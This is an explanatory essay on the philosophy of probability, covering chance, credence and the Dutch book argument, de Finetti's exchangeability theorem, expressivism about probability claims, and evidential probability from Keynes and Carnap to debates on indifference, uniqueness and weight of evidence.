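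A single-case propensity theorist can take the sentence literally, but evidence for it is hard to find. Nobody can rerun the election, and no known law connects the features of an electorate to a chance of victory as a law might connect a coin's centre of gravity to its chance of heads. The best-system account also gives the sentence a truth condition. Albert intends the universal distribution to give a definite probability to every statement about the physical history of the world, and Hubert's example is France defending its football World Cup title in 2022. But no one can calculate such a figure. The philosopher Carl Hoefer has a more modest version of the account, in which everyday regularities such as the punctuality of trains can have chances without any underlying law. Trains run every day, but national elections are few and varied, so they much less clearly form a pattern regular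 enough to supply a chance.

Even a forecaster who believes in chances may not be stating a chance when she gives a probability. Suppose she has a credence of 2/3 that the polls are accurate and 1/3 that they are badly wrong. She thinks the candidate's chance is 5% if they are accurate and 80% if they are badly wrong. The same averaging that gave Lewis's 62% gives her an overall credence of 2/3 × 0.05 + 1/3 × 0.80 = 0.30. She is right to forecast 30%, although she is certain that the chance is not 30%.

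When the polls close on election night, the ballots already cast determine who has more votes, so apart from errors in the count, a candidate's chance of winning is 0 or 1. Forecasters keep publishing figures such as 30% for hours afterwards and revise them as results arrive. These figures can be reasonable even though they cannot be the candidate's chance of winning.

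## Probability as credence

The votes are fixed once the polls close, so forecasters who still give a candidate a 30% chance must be describing something other than the ballots. In the 1920s Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician in Cambridge, and Bruno de Finetti, a mathematician in Italy, independently proposed that such figures measure a person's confidence. Ramsey wrote his paper in 1926, and it was published posthumously in 1931. De Finetti had finished a full account of his version by April 1928. On their theory, which the philosopher Donald Gillies explains in *The subjective theory*, people should strictly speak of a particular person's probability of rain, not "the" probability of rain. Ramsey accepted that there is also an objective kind of probability, but de Finetti did not.

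### Measuring confidence with bets

Ramsey concluded that the degree of a belief is roughly how far a person is prepared to act on it. He rejected measuring it by the strength of the feeling that goes with the belief, because people feel almost nothing about the things they take for granted. In Gillies's example, someone cutting a slice of bread is very confident that it isn't poisonous, and shows this by eating it, but has no particular sensation of confidence. Ramsey took betting as the standard case of acting on a belief, since even a trip to the station is a kind of bet that the train will run.

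In a simple version of the procedure, a psychologist asks Ben to name a price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains tomorrow. Ben must name the price before he knows whether he will buy or sell the ticket. A buyer would want to name a low price and a seller a high one, so it is safest for Ben to name what he thinks the ticket is worth. If he says £0.70, his credence in rain is 0.7.

Large stakes might frighten Ben, and he might not bother to think about trivial ones. He might also guess which side the psychologist will take and adjust his price. This possibility worried de Finetti, who later preferred to measure credences with proper scoring rules. A bet also needs an outcome that someone can check, so Gillies thinks betting can't measure confidence in a universal scientific law. De Finetti gave probabilities only to events that people can verify. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist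 philosophy of probability*, points out that worrying that Ben will hide his real credence makes sense only if he has one before he bets. Betting therefore measures a credence, as a thermometer measures temperature, rather than defining it.

### The Dutch book

Suppose Ben's credence is 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it won't. He then thinks £0.60 is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and for a ticket that pays £1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker sells him both for £1.20. Exactly one of them will pay, so Ben gets £1 back and loses £0.20 whatever the weather. If his credences were 0.4 and 0.4, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from him for £0.80 and collect £1. Ben avoids a guaranteed loss only if his two prices add up to £1.

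A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and credences that expose a person to one are incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that each bet is fair according to the person's own credences, and that only the combination of bets guarantees the loss.

The argument also covers conditional probabilities. Suppose Ben's credence is 0.5 that a politician will win her party's nomination and 0.6 that she will win the election if she gets it, but 0.4 that she will win both. The rules of probability require 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for both. The bookmaker makes three bets with him at his own prices:

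- Ben pays £0.40 for a ticket that returns £1 if the politician wins both contests.
- He sells, for £0.60, a ticket that pays £1 if she wins the election, on the understanding that he will refund the price if she misses the nomination.
- He sells, for £0.30, a ticket that pays £0.60 if she wins the nomination.

Ben loses £0.10 in every case. If she misses the nomination, he has paid £0.40 and keeps £0.30. If she wins the nomination but loses the election, he has taken in £0.90 and paid out £1.00. If she wins both, he has taken in £1.90 and paid out £2.00.

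Ramsey and de Finetti proved that a person's prices are coherent if and only if they obey the axioms of probability. The examples show how breaking a rule leads to a sure loss. To prove the other direction, suppose that Ben's prices obey the axioms. Whatever bets the bookmaker chooses, her possible gains average zero when weighted by Ben's probabilities. They therefore can't all be positive, so she can't be certain of winning.

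Critics object that this gives people only a practical reason to be coherent, since someone who never gambles could have incoherent credences and lose nothing. A common reply is that the loss is only a symptom of inconsistency. The two rain tickets together are worth exactly £1, because one of them is certain to pay, but Ben's prices for them add up to £1.20. He has put two values on the same thing, which is a mistake even if he never bets. Ramsey moved towards a view like this in a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, where he treated the laws of probability as a condition of consistency in how people choose. The reply assumes that a pair of tickets is worth the sum of their separate prices, which is hard to deny for small stakes.

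Coherence limits only how Ben's credences fit together. Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain are coherent, but so are 0.01 and 0.99, even during a monsoon. The philosopher Alan Hájek complains that de Finetti's theory therefore permits states of mind that people would normally call crazy. Berkovitz answers that de Finetti also expected people to reason rigorously from all the information they have. This requirement may answer Hájek's objection, but it doesn't come from the Dutch book argument. De Finetti used to have his students bet on Italian football matches, and he invited the porter to join in. Gillies reports that the porter nearly always did best because he knew more about football.

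### Exchangeable events

People who have seen many successes usually expect more. Someone who believes in chances can explain this easily, because the successes are evidence that the chance of success is high. De Finetti did not believe in chances, so in *La prévision* (1937) he explained it by a symmetry in people's credences.

A series of events is exchangeable for a person when her probability for any pattern of outcomes does not depend on their order. If coin tosses are exchangeable for Ana, she gives the same probability to HHT, HTH and THH. She need not think the tosses are independent. Suppose she gives 0.29 to HH, 0.21 to HT, 0.21 to TH and 0.29 to TT. Her credence in heads on the first toss is 0.29 + 0.21 = 0.5. After she sees a head, her credence in heads on the second toss is 0.29/0.5 = 0.58, so she has learned something from the first toss.

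These are also the credences of someone who divides their confidence equally between a 0.3 and a 0.7 chance of heads, as with the bent coin earlier. De Finetti proved that this is no coincidence. If Ana's credences are exchangeable for sequences of any length, there is exactly one way to write them as an average over possible chances:

Cr(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>) = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> θ<sup>h</sup>(1 − θ)<sup>t</sup> μ(dθ)

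The left side is Ana's credence in a particular sequence of n tosses, with h heads and t tails. The expression θ<sup>h</sup>(1 − θ)<sup>t</sup> is the probability of that sequence if the tosses are independent and each has a chance θ of heads. The symbol μ stands for the weight on each value of θ. For the bent coin, half the weight is on 0.3 and half on 0.7, so the integral for two heads is again 0.29. If the weight were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the integral would be 1/3.

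Schwarz (2025), in *De Finetti's Gambit*, sketches why the theorem holds. Suppose Ana learned that a million tosses would include exactly 300,000 heads, but not which tosses they were. Every arrangement would be equally probable for her, so predicting the first few tosses would be like drawing marbles from an urn with 300,000 red marbles out of a million. Taking out a few marbles barely changes the mixture, so the draws are almost independent, each with a probability of about 0.3 of being red. Since Ana doesn't actually know how many heads there will be, her credence is an average over the possible proportions. The approximation becomes exact as the sequence gets longer.

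The theorem can fail if the sequence can't be extended. If you draw both marbles from an urn containing one red and one blue, the draws are exchangeable, because red then blue is as probable as blue then red. But drawing two reds or two blues is impossible, and no average over chances gives both outcomes a probability of zero.

### How people who start apart converge

When Ana sees more outcomes, she updates her weights by Bayes' rule. She multiplies the weight on each value of θ by the probability of those outcomes given that value, then rescales the weights so that they total 1. The arithmetic is simple if her weights follow a beta distribution, Beta(a, b). Her probability of success on the next trial is then a/(a + b), and she adds 1 to a after each success and 1 to b after each failure.

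Suppose three people are judging a new medical treatment. Ana starts with evenly spread weights, Beta(1, 1), Ben with Beta(8, 2), and Carl with Beta(800, 200).

| Person | Starting probability of success | After 70 successes in 100 | After 700 successes in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Beta(1, 1) | 0.500 | 71/102 = 0.696 | 0.700 |
| Ben, Beta(8, 2) | 0.800 | 78/110 = 0.709 | 0.701 |
| Carl, Beta(800, 200) | 0.800 | 870/1,100 = 0.791 | 0.750 |

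Ana's and Ben's credences initially differ by 0.3, but after they see the results for a hundred patients, the difference is only about 0.013. They get this close without being told a true chance of success or having to believe that there is one. De Finetti could therefore explain why people who look at the same data tend to agree without supposing that they have discovered the same property of the treatment.

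Carl starts with the same probability as Ben but revises it much more slowly. A person who put all the weight on θ = 0.5 would never revise their probability, even after a million successes, and would still be coherent. People's probabilities converge if their starting weights don't rule out values of θ that the evidence could support and they regard the trials as exchangeable, but coherence doesn't guarantee either condition.

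### Whether chance can be dispensed with

*Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* (Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni, 2025) applies de Finetti's idea to a doctor who gives a treatment a 60% chance of success. The usual view is that she has estimated a property of the treatment. On de Finetti's view, she regards her patients as exchangeable, and after many cases the weights she gives to possible success rates have concentrated near 0.6. Her predictions are the same either way, so de Finetti concluded that talk of an unknown chance is just a convenient way of describing her credences. Herrmann pointed out in the discussion below the post that de Finetti's theorem doesn't rule out chances. It shows only that ordinary statistical reasoning can do without them.

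Schwarz gives a further reason to side with de Finetti. In his example, a god creates a world by setting a dial for the chance of heads, and then separately decides how each toss will land. Any sequence of tosses is compatible with any setting other than 0 or 1, so it is a mystery why the tosses should be evidence about the setting. Believers in fundamental chances need an extra rule, the Principal Principle, to connect the two. De Finetti can use exchangeability to derive the same method of learning.

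But scientists use chances for more than learning from samples. They report that an atom of radium-227 has a 50% chance of decaying within 42 seconds, and treat this as a fact about radium. Schwarz observes that a strict follower of de Finetti has no beliefs about chance and so cannot say that radium has a half-life. In *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, Dawid says de Finetti greatly influenced him, but he takes seriously the criticism that de Finetti's theory is only a branch of psychology unless it has a further link with reality.

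Exchangeability also needs a justification. In *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, Schwarz asks what should come after HTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHT. Most people would expect another H, because the tosses seem to alternate. They would have no such expectation after a jumbled sequence of ten heads and ten tails. But if someone treats the tosses as exchangeable, the order of the first twenty can't affect their prediction of the next. Schwarz suggests that a reasonable person might set aside some credence for simple patterns like this one, and apply de Finetti's theorem only to the rest.

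*De Finetti's Gambit* offers a different defence. Fifty tosses can turn out in about 1.1 quadrillion ways, and no brain could store a separate credence for each. Someone who treats the tosses as exchangeable can use just the two parameters of a beta distribution. That may explain why people treat tosses as exchangeable, but it doesn't show when they should. A doctor whose later patients are much older than her earlier ones should not treat them as exchangeable. Someone who believes in chances can explain this by saying that the chance of success may fall with age, whereas de Finetti could say only that her credences differ for patients of different ages.

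Herrmann and colleagues also leave open whether de Finetti's approach extends to the versions of quantum mechanics that make chances part of the physics.

### Reporting and expressing a credence

Even if probabilities are credences, "there's a 70% chance of rain" does not seem to mean the same as "I am 70% confident of rain", because people reply to the two sentences differently. Suppose Ana says that there is a 70% chance of rain, and Ben answers, "No, the front has already passed." His answer disputes her claim. If she had said that she was 70% confident of rain, the same answer would have had no bearing on whether she was. To dispute that, Ben would need evidence about Ana, such as the fact that she has left her umbrella at home.

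Expressivists explain the difference by saying that Ana reports her credence in one case and expresses it in the other. A report of a credence is a factual claim about the speaker, and it can be false if she is lying or has misjudged her own mind. Someone who expresses a credence shows her confidence without describing it. Schwarz extends this account to chance. In his view, a person who calls a coin biased towards heads expresses an expectation of more heads than tails, and this expectation doesn't shift when she learns how a few of the tosses landed.

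Expressivists then have to explain what a probability claim means when it is part of a longer sentence. Someone who says "if the coin is biased towards heads, the casino will withdraw it" expresses no confidence that the coin is biased. Yet anyone who accepts both that sentence and the claim that the coin is biased towards heads must conclude that the casino will withdraw it. The claim about bias therefore seems to have the same meaning on its own as it does in the longer sentence. Philosophers call this the Frege–Geach problem, and it has long been an objection to similar theories of moral language.

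Schwarz's solution is to start with credences instead of sentences. De Finetti's formula supplies a weight for each possible chance and a probability for each outcome given that chance. Multiplying the two gives a credence in each combination of chance and outcome. If Ana's weights are split equally between 0.3 and 0.7, her credence that the chance is 0.7 and the next toss lands heads is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Her credence that at least one of these is true is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. She can therefore reason about chances in complex sentences, although all her credences about chance derive from credences about tosses.

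The philosopher Seth Yalcin interprets "probably" relative to an information state, which is roughly a body of evidence that determines probabilities. On his account, an "if" clause changes the information state. Someone can therefore accept "If the wind turns, it will probably rain" if adding the turn of the wind to their information makes rain likely. They need not think that the wind will turn, or that rain is likely now.

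Probability sentences don't always obey classical logic. Suppose a family has two children, at least one of them a girl, and that boys and girls are equally likely. The possibilities are girl–girl, girl–boy and boy–girl, so the probability that both are girls is 1/3. But if the older child is a girl, the probability is 1/2, and the same is true if the younger child is a girl. At least one is a girl, so reasoning by cases seems to give 1/2. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, use the puzzle to argue that every theory of probability sentences must restrict reasoning by cases. If they are right, the puzzle is not a special problem for expressivists.

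Expressivists also need to explain disagreement. If Ana thinks rain is likely and Ben thinks it unlikely, an expressivist can say that they disagree because no one could coherently have both credences. This explains why their views conflict, but not who is right. Schwarz imagines two scientists who have seen the same data, one of whom puts the half-life of radium-227 at 42 seconds and the other at 42 years. Each regards the other as wrong. Schwarz proposes objective standards for starting credences so that an expressivist can say the second scientist really is wrong. Only a very strange starting point would violate these standards. They answer the objection, but they add a constraint on credences beyond coherence.

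### Whether a credence can be knowledge

The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that credences can be knowledge, even though they are not beliefs in ordinary facts. In the previous section's medical test example, a patient with a positive result has about a 15% probability of being ill. One doctor works this out from the records, and another guesses 15%. They have the same credence, but it is natural to say that only the first knows that the patient is probably healthy. On Moss's view this can be literally true, and what the first doctor knows is not a further fact about frequencies, the evidence or her own mind.

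Buchanan and Dogramaci explain how Moss models beliefs about probability, such as the belief that rain is likely. An ordinary belief divides possible worlds into those that fit it and those that don't. The belief that rain is likely instead divides probability spaces in this way, where each space is a set of possible worlds with probabilities attached. To show that beliefs about probability aren't about ordinary facts, Moss imagines two demigods who believe exactly the same facts, including facts about which credences the evidence supports, but have different credences in rain.

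Buchanan and Dogramaci hold the opposing view that a credence is a belief about probability. They think a person with a high credence in rain simply believes that rain is highly probable, where "probable" means evidential probability. On the traditional view, she instead has a strong degree of belief in the simple content "it will rain". They reply to Moss that her example begs the question, because on their view the demigod who thinks that rain is likely has a belief that the other demigod lacks. They also object that Moss can say only that the belief "rain is likely" is true if rain is likely, which doesn't explain what would make rain likely.

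One objection to their view is that a small child can be fairly confident of rain without any idea of evidence. They reply that a child who thinks it is noon may be right in one time zone and wrong in another without having any beliefs about time zones, and that a belief about probability can depend on evidence in the same way. The child would still need some notion of what is likely, which they consider a reasonable requirement.

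Their view also needs a rule for whose evidence counts. They propose that anyone judging a probability claim should use whatever evidence that person has at the time. Someone with the November evidence about El Niño, which supported 60%, should therefore count October's 70% as mistaken, even if 70% was the right figure to give in October. The rule explains why people treat such forecasts as conflicting, but it also means that a well-made forecast can become false just because more evidence has come in.

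### Probability and what it is reasonable to expect

The physicist D. M. Appleby shares de Finetti's view that probabilities are not physical quantities, but disagrees with him about what they are. In *Probabilities Are Single-Case, or Nothing*, Appleby considers Alice, who buys one ticket in a lottery with a million tickets and wins. "Alice won" is a purely factual statement. "Alice was very unlikely to win" remains correct after the draw, because it means she could not reasonably have expected to win. Appleby calls this a normative statement, one about how a person ought to think.

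In *Facts, Values and Quanta*, Appleby compares inferring a probability from facts alone to inferring an "ought" from an "is", which David Hume held to be invalid. The inference to a probability fails because data never determine one without some prior assumption. For example, suppose a coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. For almost any chance of heads, there is a starting credence that would leave a person nearly certain of that value after seeing those tosses.

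Appleby illustrates the role of these assumptions with a machine that displays random 20-digit numbers. When it works, every number is equally probable, but machines from a faulty batch show only numbers that begin with ten zeros. A buyer presses the button once and gets such a number. That particular number is ten billion times as probable on a faulty machine as on a working one. If 1,000 in every million machines are faulty, hers almost certainly is. If only one in 10<sup>20</sup> is faulty, hers almost certainly works. If she doesn't know the proportion, the number alone isn't enough to determine whether her machine is faulty, and she has to use her judgement. Appleby points out that this need not be a blind guess, because there was a whole batch of faulty machines and the manufacturer is unlikely to have made more machines than there are people on Earth. It is therefore fairly safe to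 bet that hers is faulty.

A probability claim can be true or false even if, as Appleby rightly says, it involves a standard of reasonable expectation. If there are correct standards, then "Alice could not reasonably have expected to win" is true or false regardless of anyone's opinion. Appleby accepts that no experiment could settle the standards, and that within certain limits one starting assumption seems as good as another. This matters little for the lottery, where almost everyone would give the same figure, but much more for an election, where reasonable people might start from assumptions that lead to 30% or to 40%.

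### How a coherent credence can be wrong

Ben's credence of 0.01 in rain during a monsoon is coherent, and he may report it truthfully, but it could still be wrong in several ways. If he was earlier disposed to raise his credence on seeing dark clouds, but then saw them and didn't raise it, he has failed by his own standards. If it rains, his credence was further from the truth than a neighbour's 0.9, although one wet day is weak evidence of how well either of them forecasts. If there is an objective chance of rain, and Ben knows it is 0.9, he has violated the Principal Principle.

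Even de Finetti could accept the criticisms that appeal to Ben's own standards or to the weather. But neither covers a case imagined by a commenter on Herrmann and colleagues' post, in which someone who ignored evidence admits to wishful thinking by saying, "I thought the probability was low, but it was actually high." If "probability" meant credence in both halves of that sentence, it would mean "my credence was low, but it was actually high", which is a contradiction.

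A subjectivist can reply that the speaker is now judging an old credence by a new one. This removes the contradiction, but someone who once reasoned carefully and now thinks wishfully could say the same about her earlier view. Both changes of mind might be coherent, so a subjectivist needs some standard for how well a credence fits the evidence to say that only one of them was an improvement.

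## Probability as a fact about what the evidence supports

The wishful thinker went wrong because her credence did not fit her evidence. On the third view, probability claims are about that fit. "It will probably rain" states how strongly a body of evidence supports rain, so two people with the same evidence who give different probabilities cannot both be right.

In *A Treatise on Probability*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1921) compared "probable" to "three miles distant". A proposition is probable relative to some evidence, just as a place is three miles from somewhere, though speakers usually leave the evidence unstated. People differ in what they know, but Keynes held that a given body of knowledge makes a proposition probable or improbable whatever anyone thinks. For example, when we say that Darwin gave good grounds for natural selection, we don't just mean that we feel inclined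 to agree with him.

The 70% probability of El Niño given in October can still be right for the evidence available then, just as it is still true that travellers who have arrived were once three miles away. Keynes's account therefore avoids the drawback of Buchanan and Dogramaci's rule, as long as people remember which evidence a figure refers to.

In *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey attributed to Keynes the claim that exactly one probability relation holds between any evidence and any conclusion. Ramsey objected that he could not perceive these relations and that other people disagreed about them. Keynes accepted that his theory relied on direct judgement at some point, but maintained that its conclusions still had a basis in reason.

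Patrick Maher, a later philosopher in this tradition, argues that ordinary speakers already have a concept of this kind, which he calls inductive probability. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and you have no idea which. If asked for the probability of heads, you might answer "one half", or "either 0 or 1, but I don't know which". Both answers sound right because the first is about your evidence and the second is about the coin. The example is good evidence that people use the concept, but it doesn't explain why the first answer should be exactly one half.

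### The principle of indifference

The usual explanation is the principle of indifference. If nothing you know favours one of several alternatives over another, they are equally probable. For example, if you know only that a prize is behind one of three doors, the probability that it is behind the first is 1/3. Pierre-Simon Laplace based his definition of probability on equally possible cases of this kind. Keynes named the principle, although he criticised it.

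The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides up to one foot long to illustrate the main difficulty. If you know nothing else about the factory, what is the probability that the next cube has sides at most half a foot long?

| Quantity treated as uniform | Full range | Range for a side of at most half a foot | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side length | 0 to 1 foot | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 |
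| Face area | 0 to 1 square foot | 0 to 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 1 cubic foot | 0 to 1/8 | 1/8 |

The event is the same in every row, and you have no more reason to be indifferent about length than about area or volume. If you treat the nth power of the length as uniformly distributed, the probability is (1/2)<sup>n</sup>, so you can get any probability between 0 and 1 by choosing a suitable positive n.

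Short lists of possibilities cause the same problem. In *Ignorance and Indifference*, Norton (2008) repeats Keynes's example of a man who comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. The probability that he is French is 1/3 if you divide the possibilities into the three countries, but 1/2 if you divide them into France and the British Isles.

Physicists also need to know which cases to count, and they can't work this out from indifference alone. Suppose two particles can each be in one of two states. If the particles are distinguishable, there are four arrangements, two of which have both particles in the same state, so the probability that they share a state is 1/2. If swapping the particles makes no difference, there are three arrangements and the probability is 2/3. If two particles can never share a state, it is 0. Photons follow the second way of counting and electrons the third, while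 no known particles follow the first.

A common reply is that the cube question is incomplete. If an engineer tells you that a machine chooses side lengths evenly between 0 and 1 foot, the answer is 1/2. But the principle was supposed to give an answer without such knowledge of the factory.

### Jaynes's symmetry argument

In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Edwin Jaynes (1973) tried to rescue the principle of indifference by applying it to whole problems instead of events. If two people face equivalent problems with the same information, they should give the same probabilities. He tested this on Joseph Bertrand's 1889 puzzle of finding the probability that a chord drawn at random in a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/2 if the chord's distance from the centre is uniform, 1/3 if the angle at which it meets the circle is uniform, and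 1/4 if its midpoint is spread evenly over the circle's area.

Jaynes pictured the chord as a long straw tossed onto the circle. Bertrand's question doesn't specify the circle's size or position, so he argued that changing either should not affect the answer. The requirement about size eliminates the uniform angle and leaves a family of distributions that give a probability of (1/2)<sup>q</sup>, where q is a positive constant. Uniform distance corresponds to q = 1 and the evenly spread midpoint to q = 2. The requirement about position leaves only q = 1, so the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague then tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle, and the chords from 128 successful tosses closely matched the prediction.

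The experiment confirms a prediction about straws, which were not part of Bertrand's question. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, derives all three of Bertrand's answers from the same symmetries by imagining different ways of selecting the chord. Swanson (2025), in *The Principles of Probability*, states the principle of indifference exactly in a formal logic and finds that it allows any answer from 0 to 1.

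A symmetry argument can also remove the contradiction from the cube factory. Suppose that multiplying every length by the same factor makes no difference to the problem. Nuclear TALENT's course notes *Assigning probabilities (I)* derive from this a probability density proportional to 1/x, which is uniform in the logarithm of the size. If the sides range from 0.1 to 1 foot, the probability of a side of at most half a foot is ln 5/ln 10, or about 0.70. Using face area (ln 25/ln 100) or volume (ln 125/ln 1,000) gives the same number. But the answer rises to 0.85 if the smallest side is 0.01 feet, and falls to 0.50 if it is 0.25 feet. The original puzzle has no smallest size, which makes the total probability under this density infinite, so the method gives no answer.

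Jaynes admitted that his method also failed on a puzzle about a mixture of wine and water, which seemed to have too many symmetries for any solution to satisfy. Norton proves that a very simple case has this problem. Suppose you know only that a number x is between 0 and 1. You know just as little about 1 − x, which is also between 0 and 1, so the same probabilities should apply to both. Replacing x with 1 − x swaps the values below 0.5 with those above, so half the probability must be below 0.5. Replacing x with 1 − √(2x − x²) swaps the values below about 0.29 with those above, so half the probability must also be below 0.29. That leaves none for the values between 0.29 and 0.5, and further replacements of this kind rule out every other part of the range.

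Norton concludes that no probability distribution represents complete ignorance. Someone completely ignorant of the man's country should have the same degree of belief in "France", in "Ireland" and in "Ireland or Great Britain". This avoids the contradictions by giving up the addition rule, so a forecaster has no figure to report. The principle of indifference is still reasonable for the three doors, where people know enough to choose the right list of cases.

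### Carnap's inductive logic

Carnap distinguished two kinds of probability and tried to develop the first, the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, into a logic. In a simple case, three marbles are each either red or not red, which gives eight complete descriptions. If each description has a probability of 1/8, learning that the first marble is red doesn't change the probability that the third is red. The first marble is red in four descriptions, and the third is also red in two of those, so the probability is still 1/2.

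Carnap preferred to give equal probability to each possible number of red marbles, and then to divide it equally among the arrangements with that number. "All red" gets 1/4, while each of the three arrangements with two reds gets 1/12. The probability that the first marble is red is 1/2, and the probability that both the first and third are red is 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3. The probability that the third is red given that the first is red is therefore 2/3. Ana's evenly spread weights in the previous section also give 2/3 after one success.

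Carnap later replaced this rule with a family of rules. If s<sub>j</sub> of the first s marbles have colour j, and there are k possible colours, the probability that the next one has colour j is

(s<sub>j</sub> + λ/k)/(s + λ).

The larger the positive number λ, the more slowly people should learn from what they observe. If marbles come in three colours and six of the first ten drawn are red, the probability that the next is red is 0.54 when λ is 3 but 0.40 when λ is 30. After 600 reds in 1,000 draws, the two probabilities are 0.599 and 0.592.

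No fact of logic seems to determine λ, which undermines the idea that these probabilities are logical. The probabilities also depend on language. Carnap's original rule sets λ equal to k, so after six reds in ten draws, the probability that the next marble is red is 7/13 for someone who classifies marbles as red, blue or green, but 7/12 for someone who classifies them only as red or not red. The philosopher Imre Lakatos pointed out that scientists often change their vocabulary, and would then have to change their probabilities too. Carnap's rules also give no support to a universal law in an infinite universe. With two categories, after 1,000 red marbles and no others, the probability that the next million will all be red is only about 0.001, and it approaches zero as the number of future marbles grows.

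### Evidential probability without a formula

Evidence might support conclusions to definite degrees even if no formula gives the numbers. In a criminal investigation, the evidence may point more strongly to one suspect than to another, whatever the detectives think. The philosopher Timothy Williamson calls such degrees evidential probabilities. He starts with a distribution P that measures, roughly, how plausible hypotheses are before any investigation. For a given person, the evidential probability of a hypothesis h is P(h | e), where e is everything that person knows. Evidential probability can differ from chance, since a law of nature can have a chance of 1 and still be improbable on present evidence.

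Williamson doesn't offer a way to measure P, and argues that scientists often make progress with concepts they can't define. James Joyce doubts that evidential probabilities exist. Andrew Bacon accepts them but argues that treating all knowledge as evidence has puzzling results. For instance, evidence always has probability 1 given itself, so if you know from the timetable that your train leaves at noon, the evidential probability that it leaves at noon is 1. Yet you would be unwise to stake your house on it to win a penny. Anna-Maria Eder proposes that evidential probabilities are the credences of a perfectly rational person who has the evidence, but Williamson rejects this view.

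In *Conditional Chance and Warranted Credence*, the philosopher Richard Bradley explains chance in a similar way. If one forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.8, Bradley proposes that they disagree about which credence the knowable facts warrant. A fact is knowable at a time if some physically possible enquiry could establish it then. Knowable facts include facts about the past but not the laws of nature or the outcomes of future chance events. On his account, the chance of rain is the credence of a perfect reasoner who knows all the knowable facts.

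This avoids Humphreys's problem, because a wet lawn can be evidence of earlier rain without causing it. Bradley also considers a fair coin that lands heads on the first three of four tosses. The chance of heads on the fourth is 1/2, but it is 0 given that exactly three of the four tosses land heads. A propensity theorist has difficulty explaining the 0, because the total doesn't cause the fourth toss to land tails, but a perfect reasoner could infer it.

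Bradley's account is less helpful for election night. An enquiry could in principle establish how people voted, so the perfect reasoner would know who had won, and the forecasters' 30% would still not be a chance. Bradley allows different fields to limit what the reasoner knows, however. If the reasoner has only the forecasters' evidence, 30% may be the right figure, but it is then relative to that evidence, as Keynes thought all probabilities were.

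### Whether evidence permits more than one credence

Uniqueness is the view that a body of evidence makes exactly one credence in a proposition rational. Permissivists think that the same evidence sometimes allows several. De Finetti was an extreme permissivist who called credences irrational only if they were incoherent. A moderate permissivist might say that the polls allow any credence from 0.25 to 0.40 in a candidate's victory but rule out 0.90.

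The philosopher Roger White argues for uniqueness by imagining a pill that gives whoever takes it one of the permitted opinions at random. If 0.25 and 0.40 are equally rational, taking the pill seems as good a way of forming an opinion as studying the polls. A permissivist can reply that someone who has studied the polls has a reason not to take it. Suppose her credence is 0.25. She expects a Brier penalty of 0.375 if she forecasts 0.25 and 0.42 if she forecasts 0.40, so she expects that changing her credence would make her forecast worse.

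This explains why she shouldn't switch, but Ben could defend his 0.01 for rain during a monsoon in the same way. A moderate permissivist therefore needs another reason to exclude Ben's credence while allowing both 0.25 and 0.40. A defender of uniqueness has the harder task of explaining why the polls support, for example, 0.31 and not 0.32. The choice of Carnap's λ, for instance, affects the answer, and nobody has found a way to settle it.

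If uniqueness is true, "on this evidence, the probability is 30%" is a factual claim even when nobody can prove it. Its truth doesn't depend on the speaker's opinion, and people can argue for and against it. If moderate permissivism is true and the permitted range is 25% to 40%, the evidence does not make 30% correct and 35% incorrect. But "30% is a reasonable figure on this evidence" and "90% is too high" are still factual claims. The exact figure can also be factual if the forecaster states her starting assumptions, because anyone can then check whether it follows from them. For example, with three colours and a λ of 3, six reds in ten draws give a probability of 7/13 for red.

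Two forecasters who disagree often have different evidence, in which case neither uniqueness nor permissivism implies that one of them is wrong. If they shared their evidence and still disagreed, a defender of uniqueness would conclude that at least one of them had made a mistake, while a permissivist would want to know how far apart their probabilities were.

### Weight of evidence

Suppose one coin has landed heads 5,000 times in 10,000 tosses, and a second coin, which you have never seen, might be bent in either direction. You might say that each has a 50% probability of landing heads next, but you have much more evidence for the first figure. Keynes called the amount of evidence its weight. *A Treatise on Probability* metaphorically describes weight as the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence, and probability as the difference between them. New relevant evidence always adds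 weight, whether it raises or lowers the probability.

The two probabilities respond differently to new evidence. Suppose you start by giving equal weight to every possible bias for each coin, and each coin then lands heads ten times in a row. Your probability of another head rises from 0.5 to 5,011/10,012, or 0.5005, for the first coin. For the coin you had never seen, it rises to 11/12, or 0.92.

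Each figure correctly measures how far the evidence for it supports heads, so Keynes denied that the first 50% is more likely to be the true probability. More evidence, which Keynes called greater weight, also does not always reduce the spread of an estimate. In his example, a quantity is 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, and 5 is the most probable. New evidence then rules out 6 and 7. The weight has increased, but the spread can be larger than before.

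Keynes doubted that weight mattered much in practice. His doubt was reasonable for a single bet on the next toss, since a ticket that pays £1 for heads is worth £0.50 with either coin. Weight matters more to someone who can wait, because watching ten tosses before betting could be very useful with the unknown coin and almost useless with the other. Keynes saw that people should often collect more evidence before acting, but he found no principle for deciding when to stop. He also thought it was often impossible to say which of two bodies of evidence was larger, unless one included the other.

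### Interval-valued probabilities

A forecaster could report weight by replacing the single figure with a range, such as 0.49 to 0.51 for the first coin and 0 to 1 for the unknown one. Philosophers call these imprecise probabilities, and usually represent each one with a set of probability distributions. Keynes thought some probabilities have no numerical value. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, he wrote, there may be no answer to whether rain is more likely than not. Bradley also allows that even all the knowable facts may not determine an exact chance.

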